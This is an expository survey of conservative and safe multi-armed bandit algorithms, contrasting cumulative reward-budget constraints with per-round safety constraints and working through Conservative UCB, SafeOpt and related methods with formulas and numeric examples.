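# Conservative bandits: from limits on total reward to safety in every round

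## Bandit problems and two ways to state a safety constraint

In a bandit problem, a learner (usually a computer program) repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. Each action is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees a noisy reward for that arm only, so it sometimes has to give up some reward to learn about the others. Researchers have used the model for clinical trials, recommendation systems, pricing and website layout.

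Conservative bandits are bandit problems with a limit on how much the learner may lose while it learns. A default action, called the baseline, already works tolerably well, and the learner must not do much worse. Since 2016, researchers have stated this limit in two main ways, which permit very different kinds of experiment. One applies to the total reward so far, and the other applies to each round separately.

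### Rewards, regret and optimism

The simplest version has finitely many arms. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) labels the default arm 0 and the alternatives 1 to K. Each play of arm i returns its mean reward μ_i, which is between 0 and 1, plus independent noise. The noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning large deviations are at most about as likely as under a bell curve of fixed width.

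The usual score is regret, the reward from always playing the best arm minus the reward the learner actually collected. Most theorems bound a steadier quantity, pseudo-regret, which replaces every reward by its mean. If arm i falls short of the best arm by Δ_i, and the learner plays it T_i times, then

pseudo-regret = Σ_i T_i Δ_i.

Regret and pseudo-regret have the same expectation, but pseudo-regret leaves out the randomness in the rewards and counts only the loss from the learner's choices. A learner is making progress if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

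To decide what to play, the learner keeps a confidence interval for each mean. Wu and colleagues centre it on the average reward seen from arm i and give it the half-width

√(ψ(T_i) / T_i), with ψ(s) = 2 log(K s³/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all these intervals contain the true means in all rounds at once. The means lie between 0 and 1, and the intervals shrink slowly on that scale. With four alternative arms, δ = 0.05 and unit-scale noise, the half-width is about 0.60 after 100 plays of an arm and 0.08 after 10,000.

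UCB, short for upper confidence bound, plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. This rule is called optimism because the learner treats each arm as if it were as good as the data allow. An arm with a high upper end is either good, so playing it loses little reward, or poorly understood, so playing it narrows the interval. The standard proof bounds how often UCB plays an inferior arm i. As long as the intervals contain the true means, the best arm's upper end is at least its true mean, so UCB plays arm i only if that arm's upper end is at least as high. That upper end exceeds μ_i by at most two half-widths, so the half-width must still be at least Δ_i/2. After roughly 4ψ/Δ_i² plays, the half-width falls below Δ_i/2 and the learner stops playing the arm.

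Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by random sampling instead. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown means, draws a value for each arm from it, and plays the arm with the highest value. Arms the learner knows little about have wide distributions, so they sometimes get the highest value. Neither method accounts for safety, and both try every arm early on, including the worst ones.

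### Linear rewards and the confidence ellipsoid

In a linear bandit an action is a vector x of d numbers, and its reward is

Y = ⟨x, θ⟩ + noise,

where θ is an unknown vector that all actions share and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the inner product. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a medical example: x is a mixture of d treatments, θ lists how effective each treatment is, and Y is a patient's response. In a contextual bandit the learner also sees some information before it chooses, such as the patient's test results. The linear model covers this case by letting the set of available vectors change from round to round.

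The shared θ means that one action carries information about others. After t rounds with actions X_1, …, X_t and rewards Y_1, …, Y_t, the learner computes a regularised least-squares estimate

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_k X_k Y_k, where V_t = λI + Σ_k X_k X_kᵀ.

The matrix V_t records how much the learner has explored in each direction; λ > 0 is a small constant that makes the inverse exist. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It contains every θ′ with

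‖θ̂_t − θ′‖ ≤ β_t, where β_t = R √(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S,

and where the norm is the one weighted by V_t, ‖z‖² = zᵀV_t z. Here R is the scale of the noise, L bounds the length of the actions and S bounds the length of θ. Safe-bandit papers take this result from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. It holds for all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever rule the learner uses to pick its actions. Both properties matter for safety, since the learner picks each action by looking at earlier data and a single bad round may be one too many.

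*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives the full proof. The proof builds a non-negative random process from the accumulated noise and shows that its expected value never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, the process is therefore unlikely to be large. To cover all rounds at once, the proof applies this bound at the first round in which the confidence set fails, if there is one.

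For any single action x the ellipsoid reduces to an interval,

⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ ± β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x).

If d = 2 and the learner has played only the action (1, 0), n times, the half-width is β_t/√(λ + n) for that action and still β_t/√λ for (0, 1). For an action such as (0.9, 0.1), the half-width is small because most of that vector lies along (1, 0). A learner can therefore know quite a lot about an action it has never taken. Finitely many unrelated arms are the special case in which each arm has its own coordinate, so playing one arm does not improve the estimate for any other.

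### The cumulative and the per-round constraint

Wu and colleagues motivate their constraint with a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to try new versions of its landing page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Write I_s for the arm played in round s and μ_0 for the baseline's mean. The cumulative constraint is

Σ_{s≤t} μ(I_s) ≥ (1 − α) μ_0 t for every t,

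where α, the conservatism parameter, is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. The left side minus the right side is the budget, and the constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Since the learner does not know the means, it can meet the constraint only with high probability.

Khezeli and Bitar fix a reward level b instead and require of each round t, whatever came before, that

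P(⟨X_t, θ⟩ ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ_t.

This is the per-round constraint, where δ_t is the risk the learner may take in that round. In practice, the learner plays only actions whose whole confidence interval lies at or above b. These form the pessimistic safe set, the actions that meet the limit under every θ′ still consistent with the data. Other papers require the expected value of a separate cost, such as toxicity, to stay at or below a threshold τ for each action. The same reasoning applies with the inequality reversed.

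If the baseline has mean μ_0, per-round safety with threshold b = (1 − α)μ_0 implies the cumulative constraint, provided the per-round risks δ_1, δ_2, … add up to at most δ. The probability that some round falls below b is then at most δ, and if no round does, the first t rounds add up to at least (1 − α)μ_0 t for every t. The risks have to shrink over time, because a constant 1% per round adds up to 100% after a hundred rounds and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Khezeli and Bitar use δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²), which sums to exactly δ. For δ = 0.1, that allows a risk of about 6% in round 1 and 0.06% in round 10.

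The converse is false. For example, if the baseline has mean 0.5 and α = 0.1, the required minimum is 0.45 per round. Each play of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, so after nine plays the learner has the 0.45 it needs to play an arm with mean 0. If it plays that arm in round 10, its expected total is 4.5, exactly the minimum, and the cumulative constraint has held throughout. The per-round rule would never allow the learner to play that arm.

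| Mean of the arm | Change in the budget per play | Default plays needed to pay for one play | Meets the per-round limit of 0.45? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.45 | 9 | No |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | 1 | No |
| 0.44 | −0.01 | 1 (pays for five) | No |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.60 | +0.15 | 0 | Yes |

(Khezeli and Bitar describe the cumulative constraint as a "special case" of the per-round one. What their argument establishes is the one-way implication above.)

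They also show the difference between the two constraints in a simulation. The baseline's expected reward was 2.24, and the per-round limit was 80% of that, about 1.79. CLUCB, an algorithm designed for the cumulative constraint, fell below this limit early in learning. This didn't violate its guarantee, which covers only total reward and allows low reward in some rounds if the total stays high enough.

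Whether earlier gains can make up for a later loss depends on who bears the loss. For Zonlex, nine good hours make up for a bad one. In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient, so a patient who gets a harmful dose gains nothing from the others' safety. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) points out that alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good.

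### Why strict safety bars an untested arm

Means lie between 0 and 1, so an unknown arm's mean is at worst 0. In the example, nine default plays therefore build up enough budget to try any arm once, even one the learner knows nothing about. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, is based on this idea of using saved reward in place of knowledge about an arm.

A per-round rule removes that possibility. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) notes that with unrelated arms the problem has no solution, because the learner can estimate an arm's cost only by pulling it, and that pull may break the limit. One can make this precise by imagining two worlds that differ only in arm 1, which is excellent in one and unsafe in the other. Until the learner pulls arm 1, its data look the same in both worlds, so it is equally likely to make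 that first pull in either. In the unsafe world, the constraint limits the probability of a first pull in round t to δ_t. Over all rounds, the learner in the other world therefore tries the excellent arm with probability at most δ. It plays the default in almost every round, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept this and change the goal. They write that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without prior knowledge, so they bound how often the learner pulls unsafe arms before it has found them all. If the learner discards an arm the first time it causes damage, an arm that causes damage with probability p takes 1/p pulls on average to detect. For p = 0.01, that is a hundred pulls, nearly all of which cause no damage.

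Papers that keep the strict rule need an assumption that makes an untried action partly predictable, such as linear rewards. Suppose the learner can blend actions, as a doctor can combine treatments, and the new action's mean is unknown but not negative. In the running example, a blend of 90% default and 10% new action has an expected reward of at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it is safe in every round, however low the new action's mean is. If the data later show that the new action's mean is at least 0.3, the learner can raise its share to 25%. Once they show that it is at least 0.45, the learner can play the new action alone. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) takes a similar approach, starting with random actions from a restricted safe set and expanding the set as estimates improve.

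This kind of caution slows learning. In a 10% blend, the new action contributes a tenth of its usual signal while the noise stays the same size, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many rounds to measure the action equally well.

The blended action must also be available. Pacchiano and colleagues require star-convexity, which means that for every available action, all points on the line segment between it and the known safe action are available too. Doses and mixtures satisfy this, but two versions of a web page normally do not. Safe learning is also possible without linearity. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) gives a method that learns safely when the reward and safety functions are only monotonic.

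Even with suitable structure, the learner needs slack, meaning that the known action must beat the limit by some margin. The margin in the example is 0.05. With α = 0 it would be zero, and no blend could include an ingredient that might be worse than the default. When the limit τ applies to a cost, the slack of the safe action is τ − c0, where c0 is the cost of that action.

The learner must also know a safe action at the outset, because it has no data in round 1 to infer one from. Pacchiano and colleagues call this "absolutely necessary", though their method does not require knowing the action's exact reward and cost. In some models, the safe action comes from the subject matter. In dose-finding, for example, a dose of zero has no toxicity.

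### What has to be safe: the action, the policy or the outcome

So far "safe" has referred to the expected reward or cost of the action the learner actually takes. A safe action can still produce a bad result in a given round because of noise. Khezeli and Bitar use the word in this sense, as do Amani and colleagues.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, apply the limit one step earlier. Their learner chooses a policy in each round, that is, a probability for each action, and then draws an action from it. The constraint is on the policy's average cost:

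E[c(x)] ≤ τ, with x drawn from the policy π_t,

where c(x) is the expected cost of action x. This weaker requirement makes unrelated arms accessible again. In the running example the learner may play the default with probability 0.9 and an untested arm with probability 0.1, for an expected reward of at least 0.45. It is the same arithmetic as the blend, except that nobody receives a blend. One round in ten gets the untested arm at full strength.

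Chen and colleagues object to the averaged constraint. They consider a harmless arm with mean reward 0.5 and risk 0, and a harmful arm with reward 1 and risk 1. If the limit on risk is 0.1, the best policy under the averaged constraint plays the harmful arm a tenth of the time, even after the learner knows it is harmful. If each round is a separate person, about a hundred people in a thousand receive the harmful arm, and the objection seems right. It has much less force where the rounds are page views and the cost is a little lost revenue. There, the averaged constraint gives the learner considerable freedom to explore.

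One can also require that the outcome itself be safe. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised cost C_t, noise included:

P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Their concern is with actions that affect the spread of outcomes as well as the average. A higher dose may raise the expected toxicity and also make the response less predictable, and a limit on the expectation does nothing about the unpredictability. In their model a dose has a known effect g between 0 and 1 that multiplies both the mean cost m and the noise, whose scale is κ. A dose is then safe if

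g · (m + κ √(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

With m = 0.5, κ = 0.2, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a limit on expected cost permits the full dose, at which symmetric noise pushes the actual cost over the threshold half the time. The formula permits g of about 0.51. Part of that reduction comes from not knowing the shape of the noise. If the noise were known to be exactly Gaussian, g could be about 0.60.

Dragazis and Pacchiano keep this δ separate from δ′, the risk that the confidence set for the cost parameter is wrong. More data narrows the confidence set, which lets the learner choose larger doses. But it does not reduce the noise in the next patient's response, so even a learner that knew m exactly would have to stay at 0.51.

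## Before 2016: protecting a default action, and safe optimisation

One can also write the cumulative constraint as a limit on regret. After t rounds, the learner's regret to the default action is the default's expected total, μ_0 t, minus the learner's own. The constraint requires

regret to the default after t rounds ≤ α μ_0 t.

Before 2016, several researchers had studied regret relative to a default action, mostly in a problem where the learner gets information about the other actions without trying them. Others, working on medical stimulation and flying robots, had required every trial to be safe.

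### Protecting an action when the learner sees every reward

In prediction with expert advice, the learner sees the reward of every action after each round, including those it did not take. An investor is in roughly this position, since the prices of shares they did not buy are public. The learner spreads its weight over N actions and receives the weighted average of their rewards. After T rounds, the regret of standard algorithms relative to the best single action is at most of order √(T log N), even if an opponent chooses the rewards.

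These algorithms can still do worse than a simple default. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, consider two actions whose rewards alternate, 1, 0, 1, 0 for one and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other. The default of weighting both actions equally earns exactly T/2 over T rounds. A standard algorithm moves a weight of about 1/√T towards the action that has just done well, just before the other action's turn. Compared with the default, it loses about 1/√T in every second round, or about 50 in total if T = 10,000.

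Their remedy, Phased Aggression, starts with a standard algorithm whose regret is at most R. The learner gives that algorithm a 1/R share of the weight and the default the rest, so it can fall at most R × 1/R = 1 behind the default. The phase ends when the best action has earned 2R more reward than the default. By then the standard algorithm is at least R ahead of the default, so its 1/R share has gained at least 1. The learner then restarts the algorithm with twice the share. It can lose at most 2 in the second phase, and the earlier gain covers 1 of that. In the third phase it can lose at most 4, and earlier gains cover 3 of that. The regret to the default therefore never exceeds 1, while the regret to the best action is at most 2R(log R + 1).

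That is almost enough to meet the cumulative constraint. With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the permitted regret αμ_0 t reaches 1 after 20 rounds. A learner that plays the default for 20 rounds and then starts Phased Aggression satisfies the constraint in every round, in expectation over its own random choices.

A second algorithm of theirs, D-Prod, needs no restarts. It multiplies the weight of action i after each round by

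1 + η (g_i − g_0),

where g_i is that action's reward, g_0 is the default's and η is a small step size. The default's own factor is always 1. If the default starts with weight 1 − η, the regret to it is at most −ln(1 − η)/η, which is below 1.4 for every η up to 1/2. The update uses the difference between each action's reward and the default's in the same round, so the learner has to see both. It can keep nearly all its weight on the default, watch the alternatives and move only when one of them has proved better.

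*Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) had earlier let the learner give each action i a prior weight ρ_i, with regret to that action of order √(T log(1/ρ_i)). If the default action gets ρ_0 = 1 − 1/T, the logarithm is about 1/T and its regret bound is a constant. The other actions share the remaining weight of 1/T, which adds only a logarithm to their bounds.

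Koolen (2013), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, worked out exactly which pairs of regrets are possible with two actions. For large T, any prior q gives regrets of √(T ln(1/q)) and √(T ln(1/(1−q))), but these pairs are far from optimal. With equal regrets, the formula gives about 0.83√T for each action, while the optimum is about 0.40√T. For very unequal regrets, the smaller of the two exceeds its optimum by an even larger factor. The regret to the default can be exactly zero only if the learner accepts regret T to the other action, because an opponent can make any weight on the other action lose. Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, used a similar idea for a different purpose, combining a safe algorithm with an opportunistic one to do well on easy data without giving up the worst-case guarantee.

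### What protection costs in a bandit problem

A bandit learner that stays with the default learns nothing about the alternatives. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, measured how much this matters. Number the arms 0 to K, with 0 as the default, and let B_i be the worst regret to arm i after n rounds, over all possible means. Up to constant factors, the achievable combinations are those with

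B_i ≥ min{ n, Σ_{j≠i} n/B_j } for every i.

If all arms get the same guarantee, each B_i is √(nK), the usual worst-case regret. With one alternative, halving B_0 doubles B_1. Keeping B_0 constant makes B_1 grow in proportion to n, so the learner has in effect stopped learning.

The proof compares a case where the alternative is worse than the default by ε with one where it is better by ε. A learner that overlooks the better alternative loses εn, so to guarantee a regret of at most B_1, it must be able to detect a gap ε of order B_1/n. With noise of fixed size, that takes on the order of 1/ε² plays of the alternative. When the alternative is worse, each of those plays loses ε, for a total loss of order 1/ε, or n/B_1. The losses from different alternatives add up, because playing one gives no information about the others.

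The table below compares the two problems for 10,000 rounds and one alternative. The middle column uses the formula with the prior q, which is achievable but not optimal, and the last column is n/B_0 without constant factors. The growth down each column therefore matters more than the individual entries.

| Regret allowed to the default | Regret to the alternative if the learner sees both rewards | Regret to the alternative if it sees only the reward of the arm it plays |
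| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 68 | 100 |
| 50 | 123 | 200 |
| 10 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 303 | 10,000 |

Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". They also hold, up to a logarithmic factor, when an opponent chooses the rewards. Lattimore left open whether that factor is necessary.

### Unbalanced MOSS and the final round

Lattimore also gave an algorithm that reaches this frontier. It modifies MOSS, a relative of UCB by Audibert and Bubeck with worst-case regret of order √(nK). Unbalanced MOSS takes the targets B_0, …, B_K as inputs, sets n_i = n²/B_i² and plays the arm with the highest value of

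μ̂_i + √( (4/T_i) log₊(n_i/T_i) ) − B_i/n.

Here μ̂_i is the average reward seen from arm i, T_i is again its number of plays, and log₊ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. The middle term is an exploration bonus, which disappears after n_i plays. The last term is a fixed handicap, larger for arms with weaker guarantees. An alternative that is better than the default by less than its handicap may never replace it. Over n rounds, this adds at most n × B_i/n = B_i to the regret, which is the amount the learner has accepted for that arm.

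In Lattimore's two-arm simulation, n was 5,000 and the targets were about 17 for the favoured arm and 292 for the other. These gave handicaps of 0.003 and 0.058. The other arm's bonus ran out after 292 plays. Unbalanced MOSS did much better than MOSS when the favoured arm was best and much worse when it was not. With ten arms, it did better only when one of the two most favoured arms was best.

The theorem bounds the expected regret to arm i by 252 B_i, and the constant is large enough to matter. In the running example, there are four alternatives and the permitted regret at the end is 0.05n. The guarantee on each alternative is informative only if 252 B_i is below n. The frontier then forces B_0 above 4 × 252 = 1,008, so the bound on the regret to the default is at least 254,000. This fits within 0.05n only after about five million rounds. Lattimore notes that careful tuning would improve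 the constants but does not expect much practical gain from it.

To use the algorithm for a revenue constraint, Wu and colleagues set

B_i = √(nK) + K/(αμ_0) for the alternatives and B_0 = nK/B_i for the default.

This choice always makes B_0 smaller than αμ_0 n, the permitted regret in the final round. For n = 10,000 and four alternatives, B_i is 280, B_0 is about 143 and the permitted regret is 500. The learner has to know μ_0 in advance to compute these numbers.

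However, the permitted regret reaches 500 only at the end, and after 100 rounds it is 5. The index of Unbalanced MOSS does not depend on the reward collected so far, and an arm that has never been played has an infinite bonus, so the algorithm tries every arm at the start. Suppose the only alternative to the default has mean 0. After one play of each arm, the expected total is 0.5 but the cumulative constraint requires 0.9, so the algorithm breaks the constraint in round 2, although it may well satisfy it in round 10,000.

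This freedom to explore early helped Unbalanced MOSS in the 2016 simulations. Wu and colleagues thought that modifying it to keep to the limit throughout might be possible, but would substantially raise its worst-case regret.

In Koolen's setting, a learner that guarantees a regret of at most r at the end must also stay within r at every earlier time, because an opponent can give the default no further losses and leave the learner no chance to catch up. In a bandit problem with fixed means, a learner that has fallen behind the default can catch up by finding a better arm, so a guarantee for the final round does not imply the same guarantee for earlier rounds.

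### SafeOpt: safety at every evaluation

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to find good settings for electrodes implanted near the spinal cord, where a bad setting can be painful. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the maximum of an unknown function f from noisy measurements, and every point x_t that it tries must satisfy f(x_t) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. The constraint applies in every round and uses the reward itself to measure safety.

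SafeOpt needs a seed set of at least one point the user already knows to be safe. It also assumes that nearby points have similar values, and expresses this assumption statistically by modelling the unknown function f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After each measurement, the Gaussian process gives every point x an estimate of f(x) and a standard deviation, which is small near measured points and large far from them. SafeOpt turns these into a confidence interval from ℓ(x) to u(x), and intersects it with the earlier intervals so that it can only shrink. The user must also supply a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change with distance.

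Each round then has four steps:

1. SafeOpt enlarges the safe set. A new point x′ enters if some safe point x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
2. It finds the expanders, the safe points that could bring new points into the set if their true value were as high as u(x).
3. It finds the maximisers, the safe points whose upper bound u(x) is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any of these could still be the best safe point.
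4. It measures the expander or maximiser with the widest interval.

Suppose h = 1, L = 2 and the seed is at position 0, with a lower bound of 1.6 on f. Every point within (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3 of the seed is then safe. If measurements at 0.3 give a lower bound of 1.8, the safe set extends to 0.7, but if they give only 1.1, it extends to 0.35. The expansion stops where f dips below the threshold, even if there is a much better region on the other side. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best point that a safe learner could reach from the seed set, whose value may be well below the global maximum.

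SafeOpt needs the expanders because a rule that relies on optimism alone can stop finding better points. Safe-UCB, a simpler rule in the same paper, always plays the safe point with the highest upper bound. It tends to ignore points on the edge of the safe set with rewards just above the threshold, although measuring them may be the only way to reach a better region. In simulations on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt on average found better points than Safe-UCB within 100 rounds. Both were very unlikely to sample a value below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB, which has no safety rule, did so several times.

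Safety results were similar in tests on film ratings and on recordings from rats with spinal injuries, where SafeOpt rarely violated the safety constraint. Both tests replayed existing data, so no viewer or animal was exposed to the algorithm's choices.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every point that SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it can name a point within ε of the best reachable one. That number grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly with 1/ε². The guarantee depends on very wide intervals. They extend √β_t standard deviations to each side of the estimate, with

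β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where B limits the complexity of f and γ_t measures how much t observations can reveal about it. Even with γ_t = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is more than 200 standard deviations in round 10. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to tune a flying robot without a Lipschitz constant, and simply set β to 2 in its experiments. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but the 2015 theorem does not cover it.

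SafeOpt has no bound on cumulative regret. It keeps measuring whatever is most uncertain, including expanders already known to be mediocre, and its theorem covers only the quality of the point it finally recommends. A user could get a crude regret bound, relative to the reachable optimum, by stopping there and repeating that point forever. Bounds for learners that must earn reward and stay safe in every round came later, and *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) provided them for Gaussian processes.

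The strict constraint thus predates conservative bandits by a year. Wu and colleagues cited SafeOpt but set it aside because its objective and techniques were substantially different. Later work on per-round safety in bandits adopted a requirement that already existed in optimisation and combined it with the aim of low cumulative regret.

### StageOpt and a clinical test

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists eight descendants of SafeOpt. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separated the safety measurements from the quantity to maximise, so that a therapy could have one score for comfort and another for effectiveness. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only expanders until the safe set stops growing, and then runs GP-UCB inside that set. "Stagewise" refers to these two phases, but some bandit papers use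 "stage-wise" for a constraint on each round. A newer confidence bound also made the intervals far narrower. With B = 1, unit-scale noise and the values of γ_t and δ used above, they extend about four standard deviations to each side.

In simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best point sooner. A preference-based version then chose stimulation patterns for one tetraplegic patient in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. It tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice.

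The safety result is encouraging, though it comes from a single patient. The improvement in grip is harder to interpret, because the model assumes the patient's response to stimulation stays the same for all ten weeks. If the patient was also recovering or improving with practice, later patterns would look better than earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

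## 2016: the reward budget and the Conservative UCB algorithm

Zonlex, the fictional company that cannot let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level, could run an A/B test. It would show new landing pages to 10% of visitors for a fixed period and the current page to everyone else. Even if the new pages earned nothing, the loss would stay within 10%. The company would have trouble deciding when to stop, though. Wu and colleagues point out that telling the best page from the second best can take a very long time if the two are close in value, and that a company that stops early may miss the improvement it wanted. A bandit algorithm avoids this problem by moving visitors to better pages as the evidence comes in. But standard algorithms experiment most at the start, when the company has no earlier gains to offset the losses from a bad page.

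Their solution is to keep an account of past reward and explore only when the account can cover the worst result.

### The budget

Wu and colleagues first define the budget using the rewards the learner receives. For random rewards, they use the mean rewards instead, so the budget is the expected total minus the required minimum. Playing the default adds αμ_0 to the budget (0.05 in the running example, with μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1), and playing arm i changes it by μ_i − (1 − α)μ_0.

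Wu and colleagues first assume that μ_0 is known, so the learner can calculate exactly how much the default plays have added to the budget. It has to estimate the effect of its other plays, because that depends on the unknown means of those arms.

### BudgetFirst: save, then explore

The simplest safe method is to play the default until the savings cover any loss that could follow, and then run UCB without restrictions. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and use it for comparison.

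It relies on a worst-case bound for UCB. With probability at least 1 − δ, a suitable version of UCB has regret over n rounds of at most

R = O(√(K n log(log(n)/δ))).

The best arm is at least as good as the default, so a learner that starts with the default and then switches to UCB is never more than R behind the default. Its expected total after t rounds is at least μ_0 t − R. This meets the constraint if

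μ_0 t − R ≥ (1 − α) μ_0 t, or equivalently t ≥ R/(αμ_0).

The learner must therefore play the default for the first t_0 = R/(αμ_0) rounds. If the default is worse than the best arm by Δ_0, those rounds add Δ_0 R/(αμ_0) to the regret. In the worst case Δ_0 is a sizeable constant, so the total regret is of order R/(αμ_0). The constraint thus multiplies UCB's regret by 1/(αμ_0), which is 20 in the example.

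The table below shows the length of BudgetFirst's saving phase with four alternatives and δ = 1/n. The lengths are calculated with the constant hidden in the O-notation set to 1, which probably makes them too short.

| Total rounds n | Default plays before exploring | Share of all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 13,500 | more than all of them |
| 100,000 | 47,000 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 162,000 | 16% |

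With 10,000 rounds, the learner never tries anything new.

Much of this saving is unnecessary. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, observed that BudgetFirst saves enough to cover the regret of all n rounds but ignores what UCB earns along the way. Suppose UCB's regret after m rounds is at most C√m, for every m. The best arm exceeds the required minimum by Δ_0 + αμ_0 per round, so m rounds of UCB change the budget by at least

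(Δ_0 + αμ_0) m − C√m.

This falls at first, because √m grows faster than m when m is small, and then rises. Its lowest value is −C²/(4(Δ_0 + αμ_0)), which depends on n only through logarithms in C. The learner only has to save enough to cover that. With n = 10,000, Δ_0 = 0.1 and the same constants as before, it must save about 76, which takes 1,520 default plays instead of 13,500. Those plays add at most C²/(4αμ_0) to UCB's regret instead of multiplying it.

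However, the learner has to know Δ_0. It is hard to imagine a company knowing how much the best page could improve its revenue without knowing which page it was. A learner that doesn't know Δ_0 has to plan for Δ_0 = 0, which lengthens the saving phase to about 4,570 plays and makes it grow with 1/(αμ_0)² as α shrinks.

### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB, the main algorithm of the 2016 paper, mixes saving with exploration and doesn't need to know Δ_0. Its inputs are K, μ_0, α, the risk δ and the function ψ that sets the width of the confidence intervals. In each round t the learner goes through four steps, where T_i is the number of times it has played arm i so far:

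1. It computes each alternative's confidence interval, from λ_i to θ_i, with half-width √(ψ(T_i)/T_i). If the lower end is negative, the learner sets it to 0, since no mean is below 0. An arm it has never played has λ_i = 0 and an infinite θ_i. For the default both ends equal μ_0.
2. It finds the arm J_t with the highest upper end. This is the arm that ordinary UCB would play.
3. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing J_t:

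   ξ_t = T_0 μ_0 + Σ_{i≥1} T_i λ_i + λ_{J_t} − (1 − α) μ_0 t.

4. If ξ_t ≥ 0, it plays J_t. Otherwise it plays the default.

The first term of ξ_t is the reward from past default plays. The second values each past play of an alternative arm at the lower end of that arm's confidence interval, the third does the same for the play under consideration, and the last is the required minimum. The learner uses the upper ends of the intervals to pick a candidate, then uses the lower ends to check that playing it would still meet the minimum.

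The second term uses the current value of λ_i for all past plays of arm i, so when new data raise λ_i, all those plays gain value. The learner can therefore recover credit that it had to withhold when it knew little about the arm.

The safety proof assumes that all the intervals contain the true means, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Then ξ_t is at most the budget that would result from playing J_t, so the budget stays non-negative whenever the learner plays J_t. When the learner plays the default, the budget rises by αμ_0. The budget starts at zero, so it never becomes negative.

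### The opening rounds

Suppose α = 0.1, there are four alternatives, and the learner knows that μ_0 = 0.5. In round 1 every untested arm has an infinite upper end, so J_1 is one of them. The learner credits it with 0 and has saved nothing, so ξ_1 = −0.45. Because this is negative, the learner plays the default. The next rounds go as follows.

| Round | Default plays so far | Trials so far | Credited reward | Required minimum | ξ_t | Arm played |
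| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | default |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.40 | default |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.05 | −0.05 | default |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 0 | untested arm |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.95 | −0.45 | default |
| 19 | 17 | 1 | 8.5 | 8.55 | −0.05 | default |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 9.0 | 9.00 | 0 | another untested arm |

Until an alternative earns credit, the learner makes its m-th trial in round m/α. μ_0 cancels out, so with α = 0.1 the trials come in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on for any default. At first, the learner therefore gives a tenth of its rounds to alternatives, the same share as in Zonlex's A/B test.

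It departs from that schedule when some λ_i rises above 0, which requires the arm's average reward to exceed the half-width of its interval. With n = 10,000, δ = 1/n and four alternatives, the simple formula is

ψ(s) = 2 log(40,000 s³).

An arm with an observed average of 0.6 receives credit only once the half-width falls below 0.6, which requires ψ(s)/s to be less than 0.36. The ratio is 0.3609 at s = 141 and 0.3587 at s = 142, so the arm first receives credit after 142 plays.

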